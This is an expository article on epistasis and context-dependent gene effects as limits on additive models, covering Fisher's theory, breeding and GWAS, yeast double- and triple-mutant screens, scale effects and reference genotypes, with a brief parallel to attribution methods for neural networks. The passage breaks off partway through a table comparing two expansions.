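# Epistasis and context-dependent gene effects as limits on additive explanation

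## Explaining a trait by adding up gene effects

Epistasis occurs when one gene variant's effect depends on which variant is present at another place in the genome. Geneticists most often explain a trait with an additive account, which treats an outcome as a sum of separate contributions, each the same whatever the others are. Epistasis limits such accounts, and so do gene effects that depend on the rest of the genome or on the environment in which an organism grows. People who study artificial neural networks face a related difficulty when they try to attribute parts of a network's behaviour to parts of the network.

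A locus is a position on a chromosome, and the alternative versions of the DNA that can occupy it are its alleles. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries, at one locus or at many. Its phenotype is its observable or measurable traits, such as flower colour or height. Haploid organisms, such as bacteria, carry one copy of each chromosome, while diploid organisms, such as humans and cattle, carry two, one from each parent. A diploid individual is a homozygote at a locus if its two alleles are the same and a heterozygote if they differ. Dominance is a departure of the heterozygote's phenotype from the midpoint between the two homozygotes. For example, Gregor Mendel's hybrids between round and wrinkled peas were round. A quantitative trait, such as height or milk yield, varies by degree, and usually many loci affect it.

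The simplest additive account needs only two loci in a haploid organism. Suppose that one locus has the alleles a and A, the other has b and B, and some trait takes these invented values:

| Genotype | Trait value | As a sum |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 10 | 10 |
| Ab | 12 | 10 + 2 |
| aB | 13 | 10 + 3 |
| AB | 15 | 10 + 2 + 3 |

In the table, replacing a with A adds 2 whether the other allele is b (10 to 12) or B (13 to 15). Replacing b with B adds 3 whether the other allele is a (10 to 13) or A (12 to 15). Three numbers, a starting value and two effects, therefore give the values of all four genotypes. The reduction grows quickly with the number of loci. Twenty loci with two alleles each make 1,048,576 haploid genotypes, which an additive account describes with 21 numbers. To do this, the account must assume that the effects also add in untested combinations, so someone who uses it and has measured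 only ab, Ab and aB must predict 15 for AB.

### Prediction, attribution and transfer

Calling such a table "additive" can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse. The weakest claim is that the sum predicts the trait value, at least approximately, for the organisms in question. This claim depends only on the size of the error, so it can be true even if the numbers 2 and 3 don't describe anything the genes do.

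Attribution involves the stronger claim that each gene accounts for a fixed share of the outcome. For example, of the 5 units by which AB exceeds ab, 2 are due to A and 3 to B. This makes sense only if A contributes 2 units regardless of what is at the other locus. If A's contribution depended on the other locus, AB would still exceed ab by 5 units, but there would be no single way to divide them between A and B.

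A further claim, transfer, is that the effects carry over to other genomes and environments. A breeder who moves A into a different strain and expects 2 more units there relies on this claim, as does a doctor who applies a risk estimate from one population to a patient from another.

With four genotypes and one environment, all three claims seem to be true together, but adding a third locus shows that one can be true while another is false. Suppose the table above describes organisms that carry allele c at that locus, and that in organisms with the alternative allele C, allele A adds nothing, so the four values are 10, 10, 13 and 13. The effects of the first two loci still add perfectly within each group, but the 2 units for A are correct only for carriers of c. In a population where nearly all organisms carry c, a sum that uses the 2 units will predict almost without error, but that success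 is no evidence about carriers of C.

### Fisher's many small factors

The modern additive model goes back to the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. Around 1900, the study of heredity had two traditions that were hard to reconcile. Mendel's followers worked with discrete factors that produced distinct types, while the biometricians, including Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, measured continuous traits such as stature and calculated how strongly relatives resembled one another. In *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918), Fisher set out to derive the biometricians' correlations from Mendel's rules.

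In 1903, before Fisher, Pearson examined a model in which equally important Mendelian factors combined by addition, and found that it predicted less resemblance between relatives than is observed. Udny Yule pointed out in 1906 that Pearson's assumption of complete dominance could explain the shortfall. Fisher dropped that assumption and let the heterozygote have any value, even one outside the range of the two homozygotes. He also let factors differ in the size of their effects and in how common their alleles were.

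Fisher's argument starts from a single locus, with the values *a*, *d* and −*a* for the three diploid genotypes. He measured the spread that this locus alone would produce in the population by the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean. When many loci combine at random and their effects add, their variances add too. If there are many loci, each with an effect that is small against the total spread, the distribution of the trait approaches the bell curve that biometricians had observed for human measurements. Discrete inheritance could thus produce smooth variation. Moran and Smith (1966), in *Commentary on R.A. Fisher's Paper on the Correlation between Relatives*, note that the variances of two causes add only if the causes themselves act by addition and not, for instance, by multiplication.

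At loci with dominance, the three genotype values are not evenly spaced. Fisher replaced them with the evenly spaced series *c* + *b*, *c*, *c* − *b*, choosing *b* and *c* to minimize the squared error across the population. This split each locus's contribution into an additive part and a residue. The additive part produces the resemblance between parent and child, because a parent passes on only one allele from each locus. He described the residue as behaving much like random measurement error. But siblings can receive the same pair of alleles, so dominance makes them a little more alike than parent and child. In the stature data he used, the correlation was 0.5433 between brothers and 0.5066 between parent and child, and he read the difference as a sign of dominance.

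Fisher did not believe that gene effects had to add. He used the term "epistacy" for departures from addition between different loci, and remarked that there was "no biological reason" to expect the values of the nine genotypes at two diploid loci to match exactly the nine sums of single-locus values. He treated addition as the best-fitting description of a population and left open how large the remainder was. He also proposed ascribing fractions of the variance to different causes, but warned in the same paragraph against loose talk of a "percentage of causation", which blurs the difference between an individual and a population.

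Later geneticists extended his assumption of many small factors to infinitely many loci, each with an infinitely small effect, and called the result the infinitesimal model. The quantitative geneticist William Hill described it in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* as practical but biologically unrealistic.

### Why breeders and disease geneticists add

Breeders had the most immediate use for the model. What they want to know is how much better the next generation will be if they breed only from the best animals or plants, and the standard answer is the breeder's equation:

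response = *h*² × selection differential

The selection differential is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population average, and *h*² is the narrow-sense heritability, the share of the trait's variance explained by the best-fitting sum of allele effects. If *h*² is 0.3 and the chosen parents average 100 units above the population, their offspring should average 30 units above it. Selection also changes allele frequencies, so predicting later generations would strictly require knowing the effect and frequency of every allele involved. Under the infinitesimal model this information isn't needed, because so many genes each contribute so little that selection hardly changes the frequency of any one allele.

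Since the early 2000s, breeders have increasingly relied on DNA. In genomic selection, they genotype a reference group of animals with known performance at a very large number of single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), loci where individuals differ by one DNA letter. For each SNP, they count the copies of one allele (0, 1 or 2) and estimate an effect per copy. They then score young animals without records by summing the effects of the alleles they carry. *Non-additive Effects in Genomic Selection* (Varona, Legarra and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons for stopping at the sum. The decisive one for breeding is that only additive values pass to the next generation. A bull may owe his quality to a favorable combination of alleles, but the combination breaks up when he transmits half of them. The other reasons are practical. There are usually more SNPs than animals with records, so even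 the single effects are hard to estimate. Interactions are harder still, because ten thousand SNPs form 49,995,000 pairs and the data contain very little information about any one of them.

Experience has mostly supported this choice. In a small set of simulated breeding programmes with the software *ADAM-multi*, adding non-additive effects to the prediction model did not significantly improve genetic gain. *From linear models to deep learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning methods, which can pick up interactions, are often more accurate than linear models, but that linear models remain the industry standard because they are fast and robust. The case for adding effects therefore rests partly on its taking less computing. These findings have little bearing on whether estimated effects transfer across generations or populations, and Varona and colleagues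 caution that an allele's estimated effect may not be stable once allele frequencies change.

Human geneticists arrived at the same arithmetic through the genome-wide association study, or GWAS, in which researchers test SNPs across the genome, one at a time, for association with a trait. Hivert, Wray and Visscher (2021), in *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS*, describe the procedure as essentially Fisher's. For each SNP the researcher fits the line

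*y* = *μ* + *βx* + *e*

where *y* is the trait, *x* the number of copies of one allele, *μ* a constant and *e* everything else. The slope *β* estimates the allele's average effect, meaning its effect averaged over the genotypes in which it occurs in that population. By January 2021 the public catalogue of such studies held 246,178 associations from 4,845 publications.

The slope depends on allele frequency as well as biology, as a locus with complete dominance shows. In an example from Hivert and colleagues, the homozygote without the dominant allele has the value −4 and the other two genotypes both have +4. Replacing one recessive allele with a dominant one adds either 8 or nothing, depending on the allele on the other chromosome. If the dominant allele has a frequency of 0.1, the other allele is recessive nine times in ten, so the average effect is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. At a frequency of 0.9,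 it is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The slope differs ninefold between the two populations although the biology is the same, and neither value is the effect of the replacement in any individual.

That is not a defect for prediction. Researchers multiply each slope by the person's allele count and add the results into a polygenic score, which for a disease estimates inherited risk. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients from others, a score for schizophrenia reaches about 0.73 and one for bipolar disorder about 0.65, according to the review *Decoding the genomic symphony*. Most scores leave out rare variants, so the shortfall is not by itself evidence of interactions. Additive scores can even predict better than models that allow effects to differ between contexts, such as age groups or environments. *Trade-offs in modeling context dependency in complex trait genetics*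 argues that splitting a sample by context makes every estimate noisier, and that where the true effects are similar, the added noise reduces accuracy more than the added realism improves it.

Geneticists give conflicting accounts of what the additive model assumes. Nöthen and Schumacher (2026), in *Polygenic risk scores*, write that it presupposes a genetic architecture without appreciable epistasis or interaction between genes and environment, but find that this simplification holds up remarkably well in practice. Hivert and colleagues call it a persistent misconception that additive models assume no gene interactions, since the fitted slope absorbs part of any interaction that exists. The conflict mostly disappears when prediction is separated from attribution. A researcher can find the best linear prediction for the sampled population without assuming anything about how genes act, but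 must assume there is no appreciable interaction to read the slope as the allele's effect in each person who carries it. That reading also requires other assumptions, because differences between families can contribute to the estimates. Nöthen and Schumacher note that estimated effects on height and educational attainment shrink in comparisons within families, which remove those differences. They also observe that a score explains differences in risk across a population well, but that its meaning for one patient is much harder to establish.

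### Terms from neural networks

An artificial neural network computes its output from an input through layers of arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called weights. To explain a network's behaviour, researchers often change one part and observe the result, much as a geneticist swaps an allele. An activation is a number or list of numbers that part of the network produces while processing an input. A component is a part that researchers can change on its own, such as a row of weights or an attention head, which carries information from one position in a text to another. Ablation means removing a component or replacing its output with a neutral value to see what changes. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Activation steering adds a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the network's activations to change its behaviour.

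## Functional epistasis between particular gene variants

Functional epistasis occurs when a variant's effect depends on the genotype at another locus. It is defined as a property of the genotypes themselves, so unlike an allele's average effect, it doesn't depend on how common any genotype is in a population.

### One locus that hides another

The British geneticist William Bateson introduced the word "epistatic" in 1907. In *Mendel's Principles of Heredity* (1909), he used it more narrowly than geneticists do now, for a factor at one locus that hides the factors at another. He called the hidden factor hypostatic. These terms distinguished this relation from dominance, which involves only one locus.

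Coat colour in Labrador retrievers is a standard example. At a locus called B, dogs with at least one B allele make black pigment and bb dogs make brown pigment. At another locus, called E, a dog needs at least one E allele for dark pigment to reach its coat, and ee dogs are yellow. Suppose that two black dogs, both with the genotype BbEe, have puppies. Each puppy has a 3/4 chance of receiving at least one B and, independently, a 3/4 chance of receiving at least one E. Out of 16 puppies, the expected numbers are:

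| Genotype | Puppies | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| At least one B, at least one E | 9 | black |
| bb, at least one E | 3 | chocolate |
| At least one B, ee | 3 | yellow |
| bb, ee | 1 | yellow |

If all four classes looked different, the ratio would be 9:3:3:1. Both ee classes are yellow, so a breeder sees 9 black, 3 chocolate and 4 yellow.

The E locus holds the gene for a receptor on the surface of pigment cells. A signal through this receptor makes the cell produce dark pigment, and without a working receptor the cells that colour the hair produce only yellowish pigment. The gene at the B locus affects whether dark pigment is black or brown, so the difference between B and b has no effect on the coat of an ee dog, which has no dark pigment. It still affects the nose, where the skin makes dark pigment even in ee dogs. Yellow Labradors with a B allele usually have black noses, and those without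 one have brown noses. The E locus therefore masks the B locus for coat colour but not for every trait that both genes influence.

### The interaction coefficient

Bateson's definition suits traits that fall into visible types. For a measured trait, geneticists calculate an interaction coefficient:

*ε* = *f*(AB) − *f*(Ab) − *f*(aB) + *f*(ab)

where *f* is the trait value of each genotype. The same formula in a different order is [*f*(AB) − *f*(aB)] − [*f*(Ab) − *f*(ab)], which is the effect of replacing a with A in carriers of B, minus the effect of the same replacement in carriers of b. Exchanging the roles of the two loci gives the same number, so the coefficient belongs to the pair. It needs all four genotypes. Taylor, Siegel and Galitski (2007), in *Network motif analysis of a multi-mode genetic-interaction network*, describe a genetic interaction as a comparison of four measurements,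 starting from a reference genotype, which is the genotype from which the effects of changes are measured.

For the additive genotypes with the values 10, 12, 13 and 15, the coefficient is 15 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 0, so three of the values were enough to predict the fourth. If a trait appears only when A and B are both present, AB has the value 1, the other three genotypes have 0, and the coefficient is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The Labrador coat has this form if black is scored as 1 and any other color as 0.

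In this table, starting from AB, replacing either A or B removes the whole trait. The two losses sum to 2, although there was only 1 unit of the trait to lose. Starting from ab, adding either A or B alone gives nothing, so the two gains sum to 0. A researcher can truthfully report that the trait needs both alleles, but no single number for A's contribution holds for both starting points. Researchers can compute the same double difference for two components of a neural network, with ablation in place of mutation.

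### Effects that change in size or direction

Interactions with the same coefficient can have very different consequences. The coefficient is 5 in each of the next three invented tables. Rows give the allele at one locus, and columns give the allele at the other.

In magnitude epistasis, an allele's effect changes in size but keeps its direction:

| | b | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 13 |
| **A** | 12 | 20 |

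A adds 2 to the trait in carriers of b and 7 in carriers of B. Someone who had measured A only in carriers of b would correctly conclude that it raises the trait but would underestimate its effect in carriers of B.

In sign epistasis, the direction of an allele's effect depends on the other locus:

| | b | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 13 |
| **A** | 8 | 16 |

A lowers the trait by 2 next to b and raises it by 3 next to B. B raises the trait in both cases.

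In reciprocal sign epistasis, this is true of both alleles:

| | b | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 9 |
| **A** | 9 | 13 |

Either allele lowers the trait by 1 on its own and raises it by 4 once the other is there.

The distinction matters most when the trait is fitness, meaning how well an organism survives and reproduces. Mutations mostly arise one at a time, and natural selection favours a mutation only if it is useful in the genome where it arises. In the magnitude table, a population of ab organisms can reach AB by acquiring A and B in either order. In the sign table, it has to acquire B first. In the reciprocal table, both first steps are harmful, so selection alone can't take the population from ab to AB, even though AB is the fittest genotype.

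Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) did this kind of analysis on five real mutations in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*. They studied TEM-1, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and similar antibiotics. The original enzyme gives little protection against the newer antibiotic cefotaxime, but five point mutations, each a change of one DNA letter, together increase resistance about 100,000-fold. The mutations can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders and form 32 combinations, counting the original and final versions. The team measured the resistance of bacteria with each combination and treated an order as open to selection only if every step increased resistance. Of the 120 orders, 18 passed this test, and many of those were very unlikely to occur.

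If each mutation had increased resistance in every combination, selection could have favored all 120 orders in which the five mutations could accumulate, even if the sizes of the increases varied. Some orders were ruled out because four of the five mutations failed to increase resistance in some combinations. Weinreich and colleagues attribute this to single mutations often changing several properties of a protein. For example, the mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable. Another mutation, M182T, restores stability, which helps little if the enzyme is already stable.

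The figure of 18 depends on treating a step as closed if it leaves resistance unchanged, although such a mutation can still spread by chance. The count also covers only direct routes, in which each mutation occurs once and never reverts. Still, no one could have predicted which routes were open by adding up the five effects measured in the original enzyme.

### Working out the order of genes in a pathway

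Functional epistasis is also one of the main ways geneticists learn how genes work together. Suppose a plant makes purple pigment in two steps. One enzyme turns a colourless substance red, and another turns the red substance purple. Plants without the first enzyme have white flowers, and plants without the second have red ones. A double mutant, which lacks both, has white flowers because it never makes the red substance. In a chain of reactions like this, the double mutant looks like the mutant with the earlier block.

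In a chain of signals, by contrast, the gene whose loss determines the outcome in the double mutant is inferred to act later. As the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* develops, certain cells normally die. These cells survive in worms without the gene *ced-3*, while worms without the gene *ced-9* also lose cells that should live. Hengartner, Ellis and Horvitz (1992), in *Caenorhabditis elegans gene ced-9 protects cells from programmed cell death*, found that the extra deaths require *ced-3*, so a worm that lacks both genes keeps the cells. This suggests that *ced-9* restrains *ced-3*, which acts later and brings about the death, so losing *ced-9* makes no difference when *ced-3* is also missing. Taylor and colleagues credit this approach with much of the concept of the signalling pathway.

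The method assumes that the two single mutants look different, since otherwise a geneticist could not tell which of them the double mutant resembles. It also assumes that each mutation removes the gene's function completely. If the mutations only weaken the genes, the double mutant may be worse than either single mutant whether the genes act in one chain or in two separate chains. The geneticist also has to know whether the chain consists of chemical steps or signals, because the same observation implies opposite gene orders in the two cases.

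Another assumption is that the genes have a single order. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* describes work by van Wageningen and colleagues on yeast strains that lacked one or more kinases or phosphatases, enzymes that switch other proteins on and off by adding or removing phosphate. The researchers measured the activity of genes across the genome rather than a single trait such as growth. The most common relationship between two deleted genes was what they called "mixed epistasis", in which different sets of genes showed different kinds of epistasis. An order inferred from one trait may therefore fail for another, just as the masking in Labradors applies to the coat but not the nose.

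### Synthetic lethality and suppression

Two mutations are synthetically lethal if an organism survives either one but not both. On a scale where normal growth is 1 and death is 0, a pair in which each single mutant grows normally has an interaction coefficient of 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Ye, Peyser and colleagues (2005), in *Commensurate distances and similar motifs in genetic congruence and protein interaction networks*, write that such interactions reveal redundant genes and pathways that compensate for one another. If a tumour has lost one gene of a synthetically lethal pair, a drug that blocks the other may kill its cells and spare healthy ones.

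Suppression is the opposite case, in which a second mutation relieves the harm done by the first. For example, some mutations make a protein unstable but still functional, and the proteasome, which breaks down proteins, destroys most of it. A second mutation that slows the proteasome leaves more of the protein in place, so the cell grows better than it does with the first mutation alone.

### Deleting yeast genes two and three at a time

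These examples show that interactions exist, but they come from pairs that someone had a reason to examine. Estimating how common interactions are requires testing pairs whether or not anyone expects them to interact. A group led from Toronto and Minnesota did this in baker's yeast with synthetic genetic array analysis. Robots cross a query strain, which carries one mutation, with an array of strains that each carry a different one, then select the offspring that have both mutations. The size of the colony they form serves as a measure of fitness.

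The group's definition of an interaction differs slightly from the double difference above. The group expects a double mutant's fitness to be the product of the two single mutants' fitnesses, each measured relative to normal yeast. If one mutant grows at 0.8 of the normal rate and another at 0.5, the double mutant's expected fitness is 0.4. An observed value of 0.2 would be a negative interaction, and 0.5 would be a positive one. Multiplying fitnesses is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the choice of scale affects which pairs count as interacting.

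Costanzo, Baryshnikova and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Landscape of a Cell*, crossed strains for 1,712 query genes with the array, which gave about 5.4 million gene pairs. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) extended the map in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, which reports more than 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 of the roughly 6,000 yeast genes. They deleted the genes that yeast can live without. For essential genes, they used versions that work poorly at a raised temperature and grew the cells at a temperature that impaired them without killing them.

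Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) then tested interactions among three genes in *Systematic analysis of complex genetic interactions*. They crossed 182 strains that each carried two mutations with an array of 1,182 single mutants, and also tested the corresponding double mutants. A triple mutant counted as interacting only if its fitness differed from the value predicted from the three single effects and three pairwise interactions. They scored only negative interactions, which are easier to measure reliably.

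| Study | Combinations tested | Interactions found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costanzo and colleagues, 2010 | about 5.4 million pairs | about 170,000 | 3.1% |
| Costanzo and colleagues, 2016 | about 23 million double mutants | about 900,000 | 3.9% |
| Kuzmin and colleagues, doubles | 410,399 | 9,363 (negative only) | 2.3% |
| Kuzmin and colleagues, triples | 195,666 | 3,196 (negative only) | 1.6% |

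The shares are approximate. The 2010 screen favoured query genes whose loss slows growth. Such genes have more interactions than others, so its share is biased upward as an estimate for all gene pairs. On the other hand, it found only about 35% of the negative interactions that earlier studies had reported. The 2016 screen tested some genes in several versions, so some of its double mutants involve the same pair of genes.

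Even with these reservations, at least nine pairs in ten showed no interaction that the method could detect, so the product of the single effects usually predicts the effect of a double deletion well. But each gene has thousands of possible partners. In the 2016 map, the average gene had about 100 negative and 65 positive interactions, and essential genes had about five times as many as others. The effect of deleting almost any gene therefore depends on which other genes are missing.

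Gene interactions, which are departures from the expected value, make prediction harder, but their pattern is evidence of what a gene does. Before the 2016 study, nobody knew the function of the essential gene YJR141W. Its interactions resembled those of genes that process the ends of messenger RNA, the copies of genes from which cells make proteins. When the team impaired YJR141W, the cells made errors in this processing.

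Whether an interaction is positive or negative is harder to interpret. Costanzo and colleagues found that, of 97 protein complexes built mostly from dispensable proteins, 20 had mainly positive interactions between their members and 5 had mainly negative ones. Of 44 complexes built mostly from essential proteins, 35 had mainly negative interactions and none had mainly positive ones. A likely reason is that deleting one member of a dispensable complex already disables it, so deleting another does little further harm, while weakening two parts of an essential complex does more harm than weakening one. Positive interactions between essential genes often had little to do with shared function. For instance, some mutations delay cell division, which gives the cell time to compensate for an unrelated defect.

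About two thirds of the interactions among triples altered an interaction that already existed between two of the genes, and the rest appeared where the pairs had shown none. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that the whole yeast genome contains about 100 times as many negative three-way interactions as two-way ones. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since the study tested about 0.0006% of all possible triples (UMass Medical School, 2018). Three-way interactions could still be rare under this estimate, because there are about 2,000 times as many triples as pairs. A given triple would therefore be about 20 times less likely to interact than a given pair.

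The scoring of triples is also disputed. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, object that the yeast group mixes two scales by multiplying fitnesses to get the expected value and then subtracting it from the observed one. They instead divide the observed value by the expected one. The two methods always agree on whether a pairwise interaction is positive or negative, but they can disagree for triples. When Chitra and colleagues recalculated 7,957 three-way interactions from the yeast study and a related one, 12% changed sign.

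### What single knockouts cannot reveal

A knockout is an organism in which researchers have deleted or disabled a gene. Knocking out one gene at a time is the most direct way to find out what each gene contributes, but it can miss the effects of genes that compensate for each other. If either of two genes is enough to keep a cell alive, the normal cell and both single knockouts live, and only the double knockout dies. If neither gene affects survival, all four genotypes live. Single-knockout experiments can't distinguish these two cases, however accurate they are. An additive model fitted to the normal cell and the single knockouts assigns both genes an effect of 0 and predicts that the double knockout will live, which is wrong in the first case.

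Deleting yeast genes one at a time misses many of the interactions between them. Only about 1,000 genes are individually essential under standard laboratory conditions. But in the 2016 genetic interaction map, about 10,000 pairs of nonessential genes were synthetically lethal, and about 3,300 further genes became essential when another gene was missing.

Testing genes in pairs can still miss functions shared by three or more genes. Yeast can survive without any two of the related proteins Cln1, Cln2 and Cln3, which help to start cell division, but not without all three. The same problem may explain why duplicated genes had fewer interactions than others in the 2010 map. If a close copy does the work of a deleted gene, the cell is hardly impaired, and a deletion elsewhere has little to interact with. One remedy is to delete both copies first. *SCS3 and YFT2 Link Transcription of Phospholipid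 Biosynthetic Genes to ER Stress* describes a screen that used strains lacking either or both of the genes in its title, partly to expose their shared function.

A knockout without an effect is compatible with redundancy but does not show that redundancy is the cause, because the gene may matter only in conditions that the experiment did not include. Costanzo and colleagues grew their yeast under one set of conditions and in one genetic background, and they expect that changing either would reveal interactions for many of the roughly 1,000 genes that had few. A synthetically lethal pair also does not prove that two genes do the same job. In the 2016 map, only 43% of nonessential gene pairs with negative interactions had related functions, even though the study counted genes as related if they worked in the same compartment of the cell.

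A single knockout that has an effect still shows that the gene matters in at least that genome. Single knockouts also give some indication of where interactions lie, since in the 2010 map the harm caused by deleting a gene correlated strongly with its number of interactions (*r* = 0.73).

Most of these maps describe complete deletions or severe impairments, while the variants that people and cattle inherit are usually much milder. Costanzo and colleagues suggest that mild variants may need to combine in larger numbers before their interactions affect a trait much. Their maps therefore can't show how much of the variation in a natural population comes from interactions.

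## How scale and reference genotype change an interaction

Some interactions between gene variants are artefacts of measurement. The interaction coefficient is a difference between differences, so it depends on the scale on which someone records the trait. Suppose that a trait takes these invented values:

| | b | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 3 |
| **A** | 2 | 6 |

The coefficient is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, because A adds 1 next to b and 3 next to B. But A doubles the trait in both cases, and B triples it next to either a or A. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the same organisms show no interaction on a logarithmic scale, where the coefficient is log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0.

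A change of scale can also create an interaction. The additive values 10, 12, 13 and 15 have an interaction coefficient of 0 on the raw scale and about −0.04 on the natural log scale. If two alleles both affect a trait, their effects can't be additive on both scales.

The choice of scale can reverse a biological conclusion. Le Rouzic (2014), in *Estimating directional epistasis*, analysed an experiment in which breeders had selected one line of chickens for high body weight and another for low body weight for more than 50 years. Weight at eight weeks started at about 800 g and reached about 1,650 g in the high line and 150 g in the low line. The high line changed by more grams, and Le Rouzic infers that alleles have somewhat smaller effects in smaller birds. But the low line changed more in relative terms, since its weight fell by more than four fifths while the high line's roughly doubled.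 On a logarithmic scale, the same reasoning would suggest that alleles have larger effects in smaller birds.

A nonzero interaction coefficient on one scale is therefore not enough to show that two gene products affect each other. The coefficient still matters to anyone who needs predictions on that scale, such as a farmer who sells chickens by weight. To draw conclusions about mechanism, a researcher needs a reason to expect independent causes to add on the chosen scale. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, give the binding of two proteins as a case where physics provides that reason. Mutations that act independently contribute separately to the free energy of binding, a measure of how tightly the proteins hold together, so their effects on that energy add. Many traits have no such natural scale, so the researcher has to justify the choice.

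### Interactions that no rescaling removes

The objection fails for sign epistasis. A strictly increasing rescaling, such as taking logarithms, never changes which of two values is larger. In the earlier table with the values 10, 13, 8 and 16, A lowers the trait from 10 to 8 next to b and raises it from 13 to 16 next to B. If *g* is any increasing rescaling, the new coefficient is

[*g*(16) − *g*(13)] − [*g*(8) − *g*(10)]

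The first bracket is positive and the second is negative, so the result is always positive. A strictly decreasing rescaling swaps the signs, so the result is always negative. Masking also remains after the rescaling, because an allele that has no effect in one background and some effect in another keeps that pattern.

Detecting sign epistasis therefore requires no numerical scale, only knowledge of which genotypes outcompete which others. *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data* develops this idea for rankings of genotypes by fitness.

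For a single pair of loci, some rescaling always removes magnitude epistasis. Genotype values of 10, 12, 13 and 20, for example, become additive when relabelled 0, 2, 3 and 5, which keeps them in the same order. Because such a rescaling always exists, finding one is not evidence that the genes contribute to an underlying additive quantity. With many loci, one rescaling has to make every pair additive at once, so finding one is much more informative.

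### Global epistasis and protein stability

Global epistasis is non-additivity that arises when a single curve maps an additive underlying quantity, such as protein stability, onto the measured trait. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) describes it as a pervasive pattern in experimental data.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular shape to work. Its stability, *S*, is the free energy needed to unfold it, in kilocalories per mole. Suppose that each mutation changes *S* by a fixed amount, whatever other mutations are present. The share of protein molecules that are folded at any moment then follows from *S*:

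share folded = 1 / (1 + e^(−*S*/*RT*))

where *RT*, a measure of thermal energy, is about 0.6 at room temperature. Finally, suppose that the measured trait, such as the activity of an enzyme, is proportional to the share folded. For an invented protein with a stability of 3 and mutations that each reduce it by 2, the values are:

| Mutations | Stability | Share folded | Loss from the latest mutation |
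|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 99.3% | |
| One | 1 | 84.1% | 15.2 points |
| Two | −1 | 15.9% | 68.2 points |
| Three | −3 | 0.7% | 15.2 points |

The original protein is more stable than it needs to be to stay folded, so the first mutation does little harm. The second does more than four times as much harm, and the third does little because little folded protein remains. For any two of these mutations in the original protein, the interaction coefficient is 15.9 − 84.1 − 84.1 + 99.3 = −53 points. Yet the mutations need not touch or affect each other. A researcher who knew the curve could describe every combination with one starting value and one number per mutation.

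The curve in this example always rises, so it cannot produce sign epistasis, but a curve with a peak can. Suppose fitness is highest when a cell makes 10 units of an enzyme, ab cells make 9, and A and B each add 1. Cells with only one of these alleles make 10, and AB cells make 11. A therefore raises fitness in cells with b and lowers it in cells with B, although it adds one unit in both. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* notes that curves of this kind can produce several fitness peaks, which are genotypes that no single mutation improves. Researchers would have to measure the enzyme itself, because rescaling fitness can't recover its level when 9 and 11 units give the same fitness.

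### Interactions between particular sites

Other interactions are specific to particular sites. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, for example, a bulky replacement at one site may fit only when the other site holds a small amino acid. The combined effect then depends on which mutations occur together, not just on how far they move the protein along a curve.

*Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) calls interactions network epistasis if they remain whichever curve a researcher chooses. The paper also explains that a fitted model may not distinguish these from interactions that a single curve can explain, because any curve applied to an additive quantity can be rewritten as a sum of interactions among pairs, triples and larger groups, possibly infinitely many. A researcher who fits only specific interactions to the stability example would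 find many of them, even though one curve explains them all. The paper therefore recommends capturing as much as possible with a single curve first.

That advice favours the simpler description, which isn't always correct. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* notes that nobody can tell in advance which kind of model suits a given system, and tests both kinds on variants of an antibody that differ at ten sites.

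### Choosing a reference genotype

Even on a fixed scale, the measured effect of an allele can depend on the reference genotype. For the trait that needs both A and B, the effect of A is 0 if measured from ab and 1 if measured from AB. Its average over the two backgrounds is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, and the same is true of B.

No organism gains or loses half of the trait when A replaces a, even though the two halves sum to the whole trait. The average also gives b and B equal weight, unlike an allele's average effect in a population.

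The choice of reference genotype can also change how an interaction is classified. Wilkins, McHale and colleagues (2016), in *Survival of the Curviest*, divide the sum of the two single effects by the effect of both changes together. They call the interaction synergistic if this ratio is below 1 and antagonistic if it is above 1. Suppose ab, Ab, aB and AB have the values 1, 2, 3 and 6. Starting from ab, A and B add 1 and 2 separately and 5 together, so the ratio is 3/5 and the interaction is synergistic. Starting from AB, the separate losses are 3 and 4 and the joint loss is 5, so the ratio is 7/5 and the interaction is antagonistic. The interaction coefficient is 2 in both cases. It becomes −2 starting from Ab, because only the change at the first locus is then reversed, from A to a.

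Le Rouzic notes that the reference can be arbitrary, such as one of the two parental strains in a cross, or conventional, such as the wild type. Some questions have a natural reference. A protein evolves from a particular ancestor, and Wilkins and colleagues observe that the idea of a disease presupposes a normal state.

### Two expansions for many sites

With more loci, geneticists need a systematic way to list single effects and interactions. Poelwijk and colleagues compare two main options. A reference-based expansion measures every term from one genotype, while an averaged expansion takes the mean of each term over all states of the other sites. For two sites, with ab as the reference, the terms are:

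| Term | Reference-based | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | *f*(ab) | [*f*(ab) + *f*(Ab) + *f*(aB) + *f*(AB)] / 4 |
| Effect of A | *f*(Ab) − *f*(ab) | {[*f*(Ab) − *f*(ab)] + [*f*(AB) − *f*(aB)]} / 2 |
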